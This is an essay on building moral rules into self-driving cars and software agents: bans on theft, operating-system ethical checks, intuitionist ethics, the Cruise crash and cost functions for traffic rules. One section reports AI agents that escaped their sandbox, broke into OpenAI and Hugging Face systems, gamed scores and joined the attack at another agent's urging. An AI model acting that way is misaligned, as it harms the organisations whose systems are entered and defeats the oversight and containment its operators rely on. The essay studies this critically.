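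The hill example also shows how little creativity this takes, since every move in the descent was ordinary steering. A planner could find that descent by searching widely enough, provided no rule excluded touching the kerb. The same search could find a way to steal. The barrier at a car park exit stays up for a moment after a paying car has gone through, so a taxi close behind could slip out without paying the $20 charge. Unlike siphoning fuel, this requires only a trajectory, and a planner that counts time and money but not the car park's loss would score it well.

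Improvising lets a car consider options its planner would otherwise never generate, but the car still can't siphon petrol from another car's tank, because no combination of steering and braking moves petrol. A taxi that could also send messages and make payments might get around this physical limit by offering a passer-by ten dollars to do the siphoning.

The step from creativity to autonomy is the weakest in the argument. Bringsjord and Sen suggest measuring a car's autonomy by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the record of its behaviour, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. An inventive journey needs a longer program than a steady motorway journey, but a car that changed lanes at random would need the longest of all, and nobody would call it the most autonomous. The conclusion about prohibitions doesn't depend on this step, because it requires only that designers can't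 list in advance everything the car may consider.

A list of banned acts will therefore be incomplete, so the code needs prohibitions general enough to cover acts nobody thought of. "Do not siphon" does not cover slipping under a barrier, but "do not take what belongs to others without their consent" might cover both.

### Whether the operating system can hold the rule

Bringsjord and Sen's second reason for their conclusion is that people can remove safeguards. They imagine a car with a separate module that forbids speeding combined with reckless lane changes. A police force removes the module to chase criminals. The car later calculates that it can achieve something very valuable by speeding and changing lanes recklessly, and nothing stops it. If the prohibition had been part of the operating system, the software that everything else in the car runs on, the system would not have run any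 module that contradicted it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, explain how such a check, which they call an "ethical substrate", would work. It sits between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level programs. Each program must come with a description of its knowledge and of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden. The substrate combines these descriptions and uses a theorem prover to look for a contradiction.

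Their example is a robot nurse with a patient who needs money. A new "empathy" module obliges the robot to look after the patient's needs. The robot reasons that it must therefore get money to give him, that it can do so only by selling drugs or by some legal activity, and that no legal activity is open to it. But it is also forbidden to break the law. Although each module looks harmless when checked alone, together they yield a proof that the robot is obliged to do something forbidden.

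The same check for the taxi could use these lines:

get the passenger home ⇒ get fuel

get fuel ⇒ (buy ∨ siphon)

¬buy

siphon ⇒ take property

F(take property)

If getting the passenger home is obligatory, the prover finds the contradiction at once, but only because someone wrote the line "siphon ⇒ take property", just as the nurse's designers had to write that selling drugs is illegal. Without that line, the remaining lines are consistent. A car that had just invented the trick with the barrier would have no line that classifies this as taking something from someone. The logic can apply a general prohibition to a new act only if another part of the software classifies the act correctly, and nobody will have written that part for a truly improvised act.

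The repair that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch is also incomplete. When the prover finds a contradiction, the system may discard the new module or look for the smallest change that makes the set consistent again. In the taxi's case, deleting any one of the five lines would restore consistency. One deletion removes the duty to find fuel when none can be bought, and another removes the ban on taking property. Both changes are the same size, so engineers would also have to mark some lines that the system may not change.

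The two had built a more modest system in their own laboratory, a stack of reasoning layers that a robot uses when a situation seems ethically charged. They admit that it fails their requirement, because plans that raise no suspicion never reach it. For example, a taxi with no concept of property would have no reason to flag a plan to siphon fuel from another car.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, had earlier proposed a stricter default, that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a logic its human overseers have chosen. The taxi would then need no rule against siphoning, because it could not prove that siphoning was allowed. But somebody has to list the robot's possible actions and classify them for each context, as a hospital would have to do for medical procedures. When the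 logic can't settle a matter, a person reasons about it with the software's help.

This default looks workable for fuel and money, because a taxi needs only a few permitted ways of getting fuel. It fits badly with the icy hill, because the car would have no proof that braking by steering into a snowbank was permissible unless someone had foreseen it, and Bringsjord and Sen want a car that can do such things. A company could let the car search widely over trajectories but limit it to a short approved list for anything that involves other people's property.

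Putting a prohibition deep in the software makes it harder to remove by accident or by casual tampering, but it doesn't bind whoever controls the software. Vanderelst and Winfield considered having each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation. In Bringsjord and Sen's story, the police force owns the car and could ask the manufacturer for a different operating system.

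### Writing the ban on taking property

A first version of the rule might be

take(x) ∧ ¬ours(x) ∧ ¬consent(x) ⇒ forbidden

or: taking something is forbidden if it isn't ours and its owner hasn't agreed. None of the three predicates describes anything a camera can see. Two taxis stand side by side while one draws fuel from the other. If they belong to the same company, this is housekeeping, and if they don't, it is theft. The company can give each taxi a list of its own vehicles, which settles that case. A list won't help with a can of petrol standing by a broken-down lorry.

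Consent is even harder to define. A filling station consents to anyone taking fuel if they pay for it, but people commonly fill up before paying. If the payment system then fails, the taxi has taken fuel without meeting the station's condition. Someone with no right to consent may also do so, such as a teenager who says "go ahead" about a neighbour's car. A further complication in English law is that, under the Theft Act 1968, a person isn't dishonest if he believes that the owner would have consented had the owner known the circumstances. Neighbours rely on beliefs like this when they borrow each other's ladders, but a taxi has no such relationships, and its makers would have to specify what evidence supports the belief.

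Paying the owner for siphoned fuel makes taking it less harmful, but doesn't make it a purchase. If the taxi siphoned the fuel and sent the owner $60, the company's formula would give a cost of 66 and count the owner as $20 better off. But the owner may have needed that fuel to get to work, and nobody asked permission. The same Act provides that taking something can be dishonest even if the taker is willing to pay.

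A harder case for an electric taxi is an outdoor power socket on a café wall, with no lock, sign or price. The owner doesn't mind customers charging their phones there. The taxi might draw 2.3 kilowatts from an ordinary socket for three hours, roughly the energy of 460 phone charges. The owner's tacit consent ends somewhere between one phone charge and 460. The word "property" also causes a problem here, because English law doesn't treat electricity as property that can be stolen. The Theft Act makes dishonestly using it a separate offence, so a ban copied from the definition of theft would allow the taxi to plug in.

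Most of this trouble disappears if the company gives its cars a list of chargers it has contracts for and lets them use no others. The contract settles ownership, consent and payment before any car sets out. If a car refuses a socket that was in fact free for anyone to use, it has to drive a few more minutes to another one. This is the default of 2006 on a small scale, and it works because a taxi in a city nearly always has another charger within reach.

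### The hiker in the cabin

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who has no other option. Caught in a mountain blizzard, he breaks into a locked, empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker acts rightly but still infringes the owner's rights, and so owes compensation. An American court had reached a similar position in *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A crew kept a steamer tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves beat it against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

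Some philosophers reply that owning a cabin never gave anyone the right to keep out a freezing stranger, so the hiker doesn't infringe the owner's rights. They then have to explain in another way why he should pay for the furniture, perhaps by saying that it is unfair for the owner alone to bear the cost of the rescue. A programmer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the hiker should break in and pay afterwards.

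Suppose an electric taxi is in the blizzard, with a passenger, a nearly flat battery and a closed farmhouse that has a socket on its outside wall. Under the list of approved chargers the heating fails and the passenger may freeze. With a penalty of 100 the taxi plugs in, but the same taxi would plug in on a mild evening to save a long detour. Neither gives Feinberg's answer, which comes closer to this:

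- taking property is forbidden unless someone's life is in danger and no lawful help will arrive in time;
- if the exception applies, take no more than the danger requires;
- afterwards, tell the owner and pay for what was used.

The last line is a duty that arises only once the car has taken something, like the duty to stop after a collision in Chisholm's puzzle. A cost function doesn't represent such a duty, because the planner uses the added 100 only to choose between options. After it chooses the socket, nothing in the software records that the company now owes a farmer money, so someone has to program that separately.

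Programming a car to recognize when "life is in danger" requires the same thresholds as the ban on killing. The company could make this easier by referring the question to its staff, who could call the farmer, the emergency services or the passenger. Someone should call before the car takes anything anyway, and a car with a working phone connection is seldom as isolated as Feinberg's hiker.

### Agents that found means people thought closed

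In July 2026, AI systems did enter other organisations' property while pursuing a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which the company set AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to solve hard computer security problems. OpenAI meant the agents to have no internet access or contact with one another, but they found ways to get both, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 took part in the attack.

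OpenAI's engineers had relied on the agents being unable to do these things. That assumption depended on how every available tool might combine with every undiscovered flaw, and it was false. Whether a car has a hose is easier to check, because you can see it by looking at the car.

The agents were also in the position of the taxi whose nearest station is two hours away. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and according to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and when honest work couldn't succeed, they tried increasingly risky ways to get a passing score. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and for stopping or asking for help, which amounts to adding a good permitted option.

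Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it lay outside their assignment. OpenAI quotes one that hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. That approval resembles the teenager's consent to siphoning from the neighbour's car. Other agents refused to take part. An agent can therefore classify an act correctly and still do it if the goal outweighs that classification. OpenAI is building training that teaches models to keep to their original task and permissions even when they discover new tools or exposed credentials.

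The evidence has limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and confined it to about a week of the events. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI models to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. The main facts don't rest on that analysis alone, since OpenAI also says that its agents broke out and entered Hugging Face's systems.

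The comparison with a car fails in several ways. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into software, so looking for a way in was their assignment, and only the target was wrong. They also ran under weaker safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public product could reduce the tendency to compromise its systems more than a hundredfold. The agents also had days to explore, and they shared what they found. Most importantly, an agent that writes and runs programs has an enormous range of options, while a planner that outputs a path and a speed can only move the car.

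A taxi company may still want software of the other kind for the errands around driving, such as finding chargers, paying for them and writing to customers. Such an agent could reserve chargers under another customer's account, or talk someone into unplugging a stranger's car. The company would have to write the ban on taking property into that agent's rules, though the planner that steers the taxi might never need it.

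## What makes a choice self-evident, and to whom

Most people would call it self-evident that siphoning fuel from a stranger's car is wrong, and would find a request for proof odd. Philosophers use the term more narrowly and disagree about which moral claims qualify. Their disagreement helps a programmer see which part of a rule people already accept and which part someone still has to supply.

### Four tests for a self-evident claim

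The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, set four conditions for treating a claim as self-evident with the greatest certainty anyone can have:

- its terms are clear and precise;
- it still seems true after careful reflection;
- it is consistent with everything else accepted as self-evident;
- other people do not deny it.

We need to reflect because a habit can feel like an insight. Sidgwick observes that people see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, although only custom decides what is polite. Driving has its own etiquette. A British driver who flashes his headlights to let someone out of a side road is sure that the other driver ought to wave, but in some countries the same flash is a warning to keep clear.

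The three example prohibitions do unevenly on these tests.

| Test | Do not kill | Do not assault | Do not siphon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Not until someone sets a limit on risk | Not without knowing what people expect and consent to | Clear about the act, less clear about consent |
| Reflection | Passes | Passes, though custom partly decides how close is too close | Passes, but only where fuel can belong to someone |
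| Consistency | Can conflict with saving other people | Can conflict with defending passengers | Can conflict with keeping someone alive in a blizzard |
| Agreement | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |

The last row depends on how the rule is worded. Hardly anyone disputes "Do not kill", but if the rule bans any manoeuvre with a risk of death above one in 420 million, engineers, regulators and bereaved families may all want different numbers. Similarly, in the British consultation on edging through pedestrians, the two sides agreed that assault is wrong but disagreed about edging.

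Sidgwick concluded that people almost universally accept the maxims of common-sense morality while those maxims are vague, but stop agreeing once someone makes them definite.

That claim is a little too sweeping. "Do not steer into a pedestrian on an empty road to save ten seconds" is precise, and everyone accepts it. But it covers very few situations, and Sidgwick was looking for self-evident principles "of real significance". A car could obey thousands of such narrow rules and still meet a case that none covers. The rules are more useful as test cases, because a planner that gets even one wrong has a fault, whatever rules it follows.

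### Certain principles and uncertain acts

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross held that some general duties are self-evident, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not injuring others. He called them "prima facie" duties. An act that keeps a promise, for example, would be one's duty if nothing else about it mattered morally.

Nobody is born knowing these duties, and Ross compares learning them to learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two always make four. In the same way, people see that they should keep one promise, then another, and once they are mature enough, they grasp the general principle. By then it needs no proof, and Ross can only suggest that anyone who doubts it think again.

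On this account, a duty is self-evident to someone who has encountered enough particular cases and thought about them. Typing "Injuring people is wrong" into a program gives it the conclusion without any of the cases that lead a person to it.

Ross denied that the right act in a particular situation is ever self-evident. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but an act that keeps a promise may also hurt someone, and no principle determines how to weigh the two. People weigh them, form an opinion that is at best probable, and take a moral risk by acting on it. He compared this to judging whether a poem is beautiful as a whole, which nobody deduces from its good and bad qualities. He would not consider even the case of the pedestrian and the ten seconds certain, since any act may have unnoticed effects.

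A car's planner chooses between particular trajectories, not whether to injure people in general. Passing a cyclist may put him at risk but also get a sick passenger to hospital sooner. The self-evident principle against injuring people establishes that the risk to the cyclist counts against passing, but the programmer must also specify how much it counts.

Ross also compares prima facie duties to gravity. Each body pulls on a planet in its own direction, and the planet's actual path depends on all the forces together. A cost function also adds up separate considerations, but Ross thinks ethics has no method for measuring and adding duties the way physicists measure and add forces. In his example, keeping a promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would do someone else 1,001. One extra unit doesn't justify breaking the promise, though a much larger gain might.

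A programmer could copy that judgment by adding a penalty for broken promises. With a penalty of 50, the car would break the promise once the alternative did more than 1,050 units of good. With a penalty of 500, it would keep the promise until the figure passed 1,500. The duty to keep promises does not determine which penalty is right. The weights in a cost function are therefore somebody's probable opinions, and the software applies them more precisely than the person held them.

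### Self-evident is different from obvious

In *Intuition and Its Place in Ethics*, Robert Audi (2015) defends a version of this view that leaves more room for doubt and disagreement. He holds that adequately understanding a self-evident claim justifies believing it, but that reaching this understanding may take a lot of thought. So a claim can be self-evident without being obvious, because people may not see at once that it is true.

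Suppose a traffic rule requires only that drivers give way to any car on their right. If four cars reach a crossroads at once from four directions, they will all wait for ever. Anyone who fully understands the rule can see this from the rule alone, but most people have to picture the junction first. Other claims are obvious without being self-evident. Everyone knows that it is dangerous to stand on a motorway, but they know it from seeing how fast cars go, not just from understanding the sentence.

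By this standard, the ban on siphoning is obvious but probably not self-evident. It depends on fuel costing money and on the parked car having an owner who wants to keep the fuel. A better candidate is a more basic claim, perhaps that it is wrong to harm people by taking what is theirs unless something else justifies it. The rule that a person finds easiest to accept thus depends on a good deal of background knowledge, which someone has to provide to a taxi.

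Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, argues that understanding a claim cannot justify believing it. One natural reading is that understanding a claim tells someone what it means but gives no evidence that it is true. He thinks the justification comes from intuition instead, so self-evidence plays no special role in explaining how people know moral truths. Programmers do not need to settle this dispute, because neither account gives them a threshold to program.

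### Disagreement and unreliable intuitions

Critics often object that if moral principles were self-evident, people would not disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics* replies that these principles are substantive moral truths, so they may not be obvious. Audi likewise accepts that rational people can disagree even about what is self-evident. This defends the theory but makes it less useful in a meeting, because an engineer gains nothing by calling a rule self-evident if a regulator can reasonably deny it. The two could follow Ross's advice to think again, spend a year doing so, and still disagree about how close a car may come to a pedestrian. But most disputes about cars, like this one, are about how to apply a principle that both sides accept, and Ross never claimed certainty about that.

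The other objection is that intuitions are unreliable. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, direct it at a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who computerised Ross's duties for use in healthcare. In one case, a patient refuses medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system must decide whether to tell its overseer. The Andersons give each option three scores, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy, meaning his right to decide for himself:

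- telling the overseer scores 0, 1 and −2;
- not telling scores 0, −1 and 2.

The program uses ethicists' verdicts on cases like this one to learn a general rule about when to challenge a patient's decision. The scores also come from the ethicists' intuitions.

Hooker and Kim cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's moral intuitions. They also argue that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else, but their evidence is thin. They admit in a footnote that the survey they cite did not study ethicists' intuitions directly, only how well their behaviour matched their beliefs. They add that self-driving cars are meant to remove human error, so building human intuition into them would be inconsistent. But drivers mostly crash because they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, and better intuitions about killing would prevent few of these crashes.

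### Testing reasons for consistency

Hooker and Kim would derive a machine's rules from the reasons for an action. Every action, they argue, has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an action plan. A reason can't be good for one person and bad for another in the same position. So anyone who acts on some reasons must accept that everybody else with those reasons may do likewise, and the reasons must still make sense if everybody does. In symbols, a plan C ⇒ A passes this generalisation test for an agent a only if a can rationally believe that the following is possible:

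C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x))

or: the reasons C apply to a, a does A, and everyone to whom the reasons apply does A too. (∀x means "for every x".)

Their example is a shopper who steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone in his position stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could not get away with it. Siphoning fails in the same way. The plan might be

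needs fuel ∧ can siphon it unnoticed ⇒ siphon

If every driver short of fuel siphoned it from other people's cars, owners would fit locking caps and alarms, and no one could siphon fuel unnoticed anymore. This result doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about theft.

A thief might try to pass the test by planning to siphon only from green hatchbacks at 3 a.m. on Tuesdays, since too few people would then be siphoning for owners to react. Hooker and Kim rule this out by requiring a plan to state the agent's reasons as generally as they apply. In their example, an ambulance driver who uses his siren to reach a meeting with his boss would also use it to collect his children on time, so his real reason is that he is in a hurry. A self-driving taxi has no real reasons behind the conditions in its software, so Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and rely on people to identify the real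 plan.

The test gives a good answer in the blizzard. If every car used a farmer's socket and paid him when a passenger would otherwise freeze, it would happen so rarely that farmers would leave their sockets as they are. But the test also rejects some harmless plans, such as a navigation system sending a car down a side street because it is quiet. If every car did the same, the street would fill up. The programmer could save the plan by adding a condition that few other cars are going that way, but the thief could then seemingly save his by adding that few other people are siphoning.

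A separate principle about autonomy covers killing and assault. A plan violates it if the agent must rationally believe that the plan will interfere with what other people have coherently decided to do, for example by killing, injuring or coercing them. Pulling a woman back from an empty street interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she meant to cross only if nothing was coming. Likewise, a car that goes ahead when the pedestrian waves it forward does not interfere with her plan, which is to let it go first.

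The principle works less well for risk. A programmer whose car takes a one-in-420-million chance of killing a cyclist has no reason to believe that the car will interfere with the cyclist, so the plan passes. But a company whose large fleet takes such chances all day must expect some deaths every year, and under the same principle it is apparently not allowed to run the cars. The principle therefore sets no limit on risk for one car but allows no risk for the fleet, much as in Jackson and Smith's argument about the skiers. Hooker and Kim also have a principle that requires the agent to choose the plan with the most expected benefit among those that pass. That would bring back the weighing of lives against delay, and someone would again have to choose the weights.

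### What nobody has to tell a person

Hooker and Kim leave matters of fact to human judgment. But a program may need facts so familiar that no person would think to state them. AI researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. A program that reasons in logic can conclude only what follows from the statements it has been given. If it has a statement that pressing a switch turns on the headlights, it can conclude that the lights are on after the switch is pressed. It can't conclude that the doors are still locked, because no statement rules out the switch unlocking them. With 50 possible actions and 200 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 10,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

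Researchers later found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless something changes it. Driving software still needs a version of that assumption for things its sensors can no longer detect. When a cyclist rides behind a parked van, a person takes for granted that he still exists. Software keeps him on its list of objects only if it is designed to.

The qualification problem, which McCarthy also named, is that a rule has more exceptions than anyone can list. His example was a potato in the exhaust pipe, which can stop a car from starting. Driving instructors don't mention such exceptions. Rules of conduct have them too. A driver should wait at a red light, but not if a police officer waves her on or the wall beside her is about to fall. She recognises these exceptions because she knows what the rule is for and that a falling wall could crush her. Only part of that knowledge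 is moral, so even a moral principle that was self-evident to everyone would not supply the rest. Language models now have much of this common sense, which a list of predicates and weights lacks.

In a minor case of this kind, San Francisco residents living near a car park complained in August 2024 that Waymo's driverless taxis were honking at one another at four in the morning. Waymo had recently programmed its cars to sound the horn when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This worked well on the streets, but in the car park the taxis set off one another's horns as they manoeuvred into their spaces. Waymo said it had not expected this to happen so often in its own car parks, and changed the software.

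A human driver doesn't need to be told that there is little point in honking at an empty car, or that the neighbours are asleep. Giving self-driving taxis a rule written for people might not have prevented the honking. The UK Highway Code bans using the horn in built-up areas between 11.30 pm and 7 am, except when another road user poses a danger, and a taxi reversing towards another taxi could easily count as a danger.

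### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had just pulled away from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal, and oncoming traffic had forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the taxi and drove off. Cruise (2024) filed a report by its outside lawyers with the California Public Utilities Commission, and the engineering firm Exponent wrote a technical analysis for Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

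The taxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it lost track of her two seconds before the impact and after that recognised her only intermittently. It braked for an obstacle it could not identify, much as the crude test that might have protected Elaine Herzberg in Tempe would have done, but it braked too late. The car hit the woman at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it set off again with her underneath, and it reached 12 kilometres an hour before wheel slip made the software stop the car. She survived with severe injuries.

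Cruise said the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed by keeping the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Cruise also had a particular reason to keep the road clear, because its cars, according to Koopman, had already caused friction with the city by holding up traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews.

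Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". California law requires drivers to stop after a crash that injures someone, and the police cited the Nissan's driver for breaking it. Drivers don't need a separate rule against moving again with the injured person under the car.

If Cruise's engineers had written that further rule, they would naturally have worded it as "Never drive with a person under the car." The rule would not have helped, because the software did not register that anyone was there. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

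A human driver would more likely have followed a different rule: after hitting something, don't move until you know what it was and where it is now. This rule tells the driver what to do when he doesn't know whether anyone is under the car. In the notation used earlier for traffic rules, it might be

□ (crashed ∧ stopped ∧ missing ⇒ (stopped U cleared))

or: always, if the car has stopped after a crash and someone is missing, it stays stopped until it has clearance. "Missing" would mean that the software has lost track of a person who was nearby just before the crash, and "cleared" that a member of staff has looked through the cameras and allowed the car to move. Cruise's software had the information for the first three predicates, since it had registered a collision and had tracked the woman until shortly before it. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote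 staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

The crash resembles both of the old problems in AI. A driver who sees a woman knocked down in the next lane and then feels a bump assumes she is still there, even if he can't see her. The car, as Koopman describes it, behaved as if she no longer existed. The instruction to pull over after a side impact also lacked an exception that any driver would have supplied. According to him, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". They had a point, because hardly anyone would have put this sequence of events on a list of exceptions, but the rule about missing people applies even if no one foresaw it.

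It is also uncertain what a human driver would have done, since the one human driver involved in the collision fled, and people don't always obey rules they understand. The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video without pointing out that it showed the dragging, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it properly. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise changed its software and filed a recall in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

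The rule about missing people would also cause problems. After a minor scrape, if a passer-by had walked out of view, a car that followed the rule would block the street until someone answered the call. It would stay still even on a level crossing or with its battery on fire. And when the Cruise car finally stopped, one of its wheels was on the woman's leg, so it was no longer clear that staying still was right.

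## When rules conflict: exceptions, costs and priorities

Suppose a stalled car blocks a narrow street, and the only way round it crosses a double yellow line, which in America means drivers may not overtake. If nothing were coming, a human driver would look, pull out and be past in about ten seconds. A self-driving car can't both obey the line and continue, so what it does depends on how its programmers wrote the rule.

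### Never cross the line

If the rule is a hard constraint, the car waits behind a stalled vehicle until someone tows it away, or behind a fallen branch until someone clears it.

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated almost this situation on a two-lane road with a shoulder. Their car tries to minimise

J = C₁ Σ e² + C₂ Σ |Δδ|

where e is its distance from the desired path at each moment, Δδ is the change in steering angle from one step to the next, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. This keeps it near the middle of its lane without jerky steering. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, it braked to a halt. Gerdes and Thornton point out that this may be safest for that one car, but it also makes the obstacle longer for everyone behind. If the next ten cars have the same software, they will all join the queue.

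Engineers often soften such constraints. The car must obey a soft constraint whenever some trajectory satisfies all the constraints. When none does, the car may break it, but at a very high penalty. This lets a car that comes round a bend too fast to stop cross the line rather than crash, but a car behind the stalled car would still wait, because waiting satisfies every constraint.

### A price for crossing

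As a made-up example, a cost function might assign 60 points to crossing the line and 1 point to each second of delay. If a tow truck will take 40 minutes, waiting adds 2,400 points and passing adds about 70, so the car passes. If the stalled driver will restart his engine within half a minute, waiting adds at most 30 points, so the car waits.

That works only if the planner considers the whole delay. The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) looks three seconds ahead. Over three seconds, the penalty for waiting can't exceed 3, so a planner that compared it with 60 would wait, and would repeat that choice ten times a second until the car in front was moved. Programmers could add the time the car has already waited, so that it pulls out after a minute. The car can't recover that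 minute, but the long wait is evidence that the car in front isn't about to move.

With a penalty of 60, the car would also cross any other double line to pass a cyclist who was going to hold it up for two minutes. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, thinks passengers would want that, since people dislike being stuck behind a bicycle for miles. But road authorities often paint these lines where drivers can't see far ahead, and there a penalty of 60 is much too low. Gerdes and Thornton therefore vary the penalty with the road. It is low where overtaking is normally allowed and stays high where the view is short, though there the car may be able to use the shoulder instead.

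The car also has to judge whether the other lane is empty. Goodall notes that it will never be certain, so engineers must decide in advance whether to require 98 per cent confidence or 99.99 per cent. If those estimates are accurate, a car that crosses at 98 per cent confidence will find the lane occupied about once in fifty crossings, and at 99.99 per cent about once in ten thousand. He adds that the required confidence might depend on what is in the way, since avoiding a fallen pedestrian justifies more risk than avoiding a plastic bag.

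Gerdes and Thornton conclude that avoiding collisions should be a constraint and most traffic laws should be costs, because people already treat traffic laws that way. Drivers cross double lines to pass delivery vans, and they roll through stop signs so often that Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way junctions, where they waited for other cars to stop. Self-driving cars that rigidly obeyed every rule might slow traffic and turn the public against them. This is a good argument about traffic flow, but it doesn't show that the habits are acceptable, since plenty of drivers also text at the wheel. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports trials of such design choices with a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

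Gerdes has since taken a stricter view. Under the duty of care he described to Stanford HAI in 2023, a car may break traffic law only to avoid a collision, and he rejects the idea that a car may speed because people do. Read literally, this standard means a car that has already stopped behind an obstacle would have to stay there, because it isn't about to hit anything, although the 2016 chapter would let it pass.

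### A price on everything

The formula includes one passenger's delay but not that of the stalled car's driver, who may be late for an operation. Act utilitarianism would count everybody, since it holds that an act is right only if no other available act would produce more good overall. Bringsjord and Sen, who wanted carmakers to build prohibitions into the operating system, argued in 2016 that a car following this theory would never get its passengers home.

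Bringsjord and Sen's argument adapts the demandingness objection. A woman reading a magazine sees an appeal for starving children and gives money, since that does more good than turning the page. She sets out for the shops and meets a beggar, who needs the cash more than she needs groceries. Then she remembers that the shelter round the corner wants volunteers. At each step, helping does more good than shopping, so she never gets to the shop. A utilitarian taxi would likewise never take its passenger to a restaurant, because it could always do something more useful, such as taking the stalled driver to hospital and then collecting food for the shelter. They think the problem is worse for cars than for people, because millions of connected cars would detect far more chances to help than any one person does.

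A taxi that diverted whenever a better use for it turned up would occasionally take a passenger straight to their destination, but too rarely for anyone to pay for it. If a journey takes 20 minutes and better uses arise at random, on average every five minutes, the passenger has about a 2 per cent chance (e⁻⁴) of arriving without a diversion.

One utilitarian reply comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that hardly anyone can benefit the public on a large scale, so most people need only consider those close to them. Mill made an exception for the few who can, and a connected fleet of self-driving cars falls under it.

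A better reply is to judge the policy instead of each diversion. If taxis abandoned their passengers whenever something more useful came up, people would stop relying on them, including nurses on their way to work. Finishing every journey except in an emergency may well do more good in the long run. Bringsjord and Sen say it would be ad hoc to design cars on utilitarian principles and then restrict how much good they may do, but a restriction that itself does good isn't ad hoc. Critics ask why anyone should keep to a policy when breaking it would clearly do more good. This question is difficult for people but easier for cars, because the act to be judged is the company's choice of software, and passengers can rely on the taxis only if the software follows the policy on every trip.

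Other utilitarians, such as Peter Singer, accept that people are morally required to give up far more than they usually do. Critics usually object that this leaves people no room for their own lives. But if a self-driving taxi followed such a morality, its passenger would make the sacrifice, probably without having agreed to it.

The argument therefore succeeds against a car that maximises total good from moment to moment and can go anywhere in the city. It doesn't apply to ordinary cost functions, which compare a few paths along a street using a short list of drawbacks. The stalled driver's operation isn't on that list, though somebody still had to choose what to include.

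### A strict ranking

Programmers can use a strict priority order instead of weights. For example, the car must avoid collisions first, stay on its own side of the line second, and make progress third. The planner compares two trajectories by the top rule and goes down the list only if they tie. Waiting and passing tie on collisions, since nothing is coming. Waiting keeps the car on its own side of the line, so the planner chooses it without considering the delay, and the car waits forever, as it did with the hard constraint.

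If making progress takes priority over the rule against crossing a double line, the car can get past an obstacle, but it will also cross any double line to save a tenth of a second. A narrower rule works better, such as "Do not stay stuck behind an obstacle." The software must then distinguish a stalled car from one waiting at a red light, or the car will pass the whole queue on the wrong side of the road.

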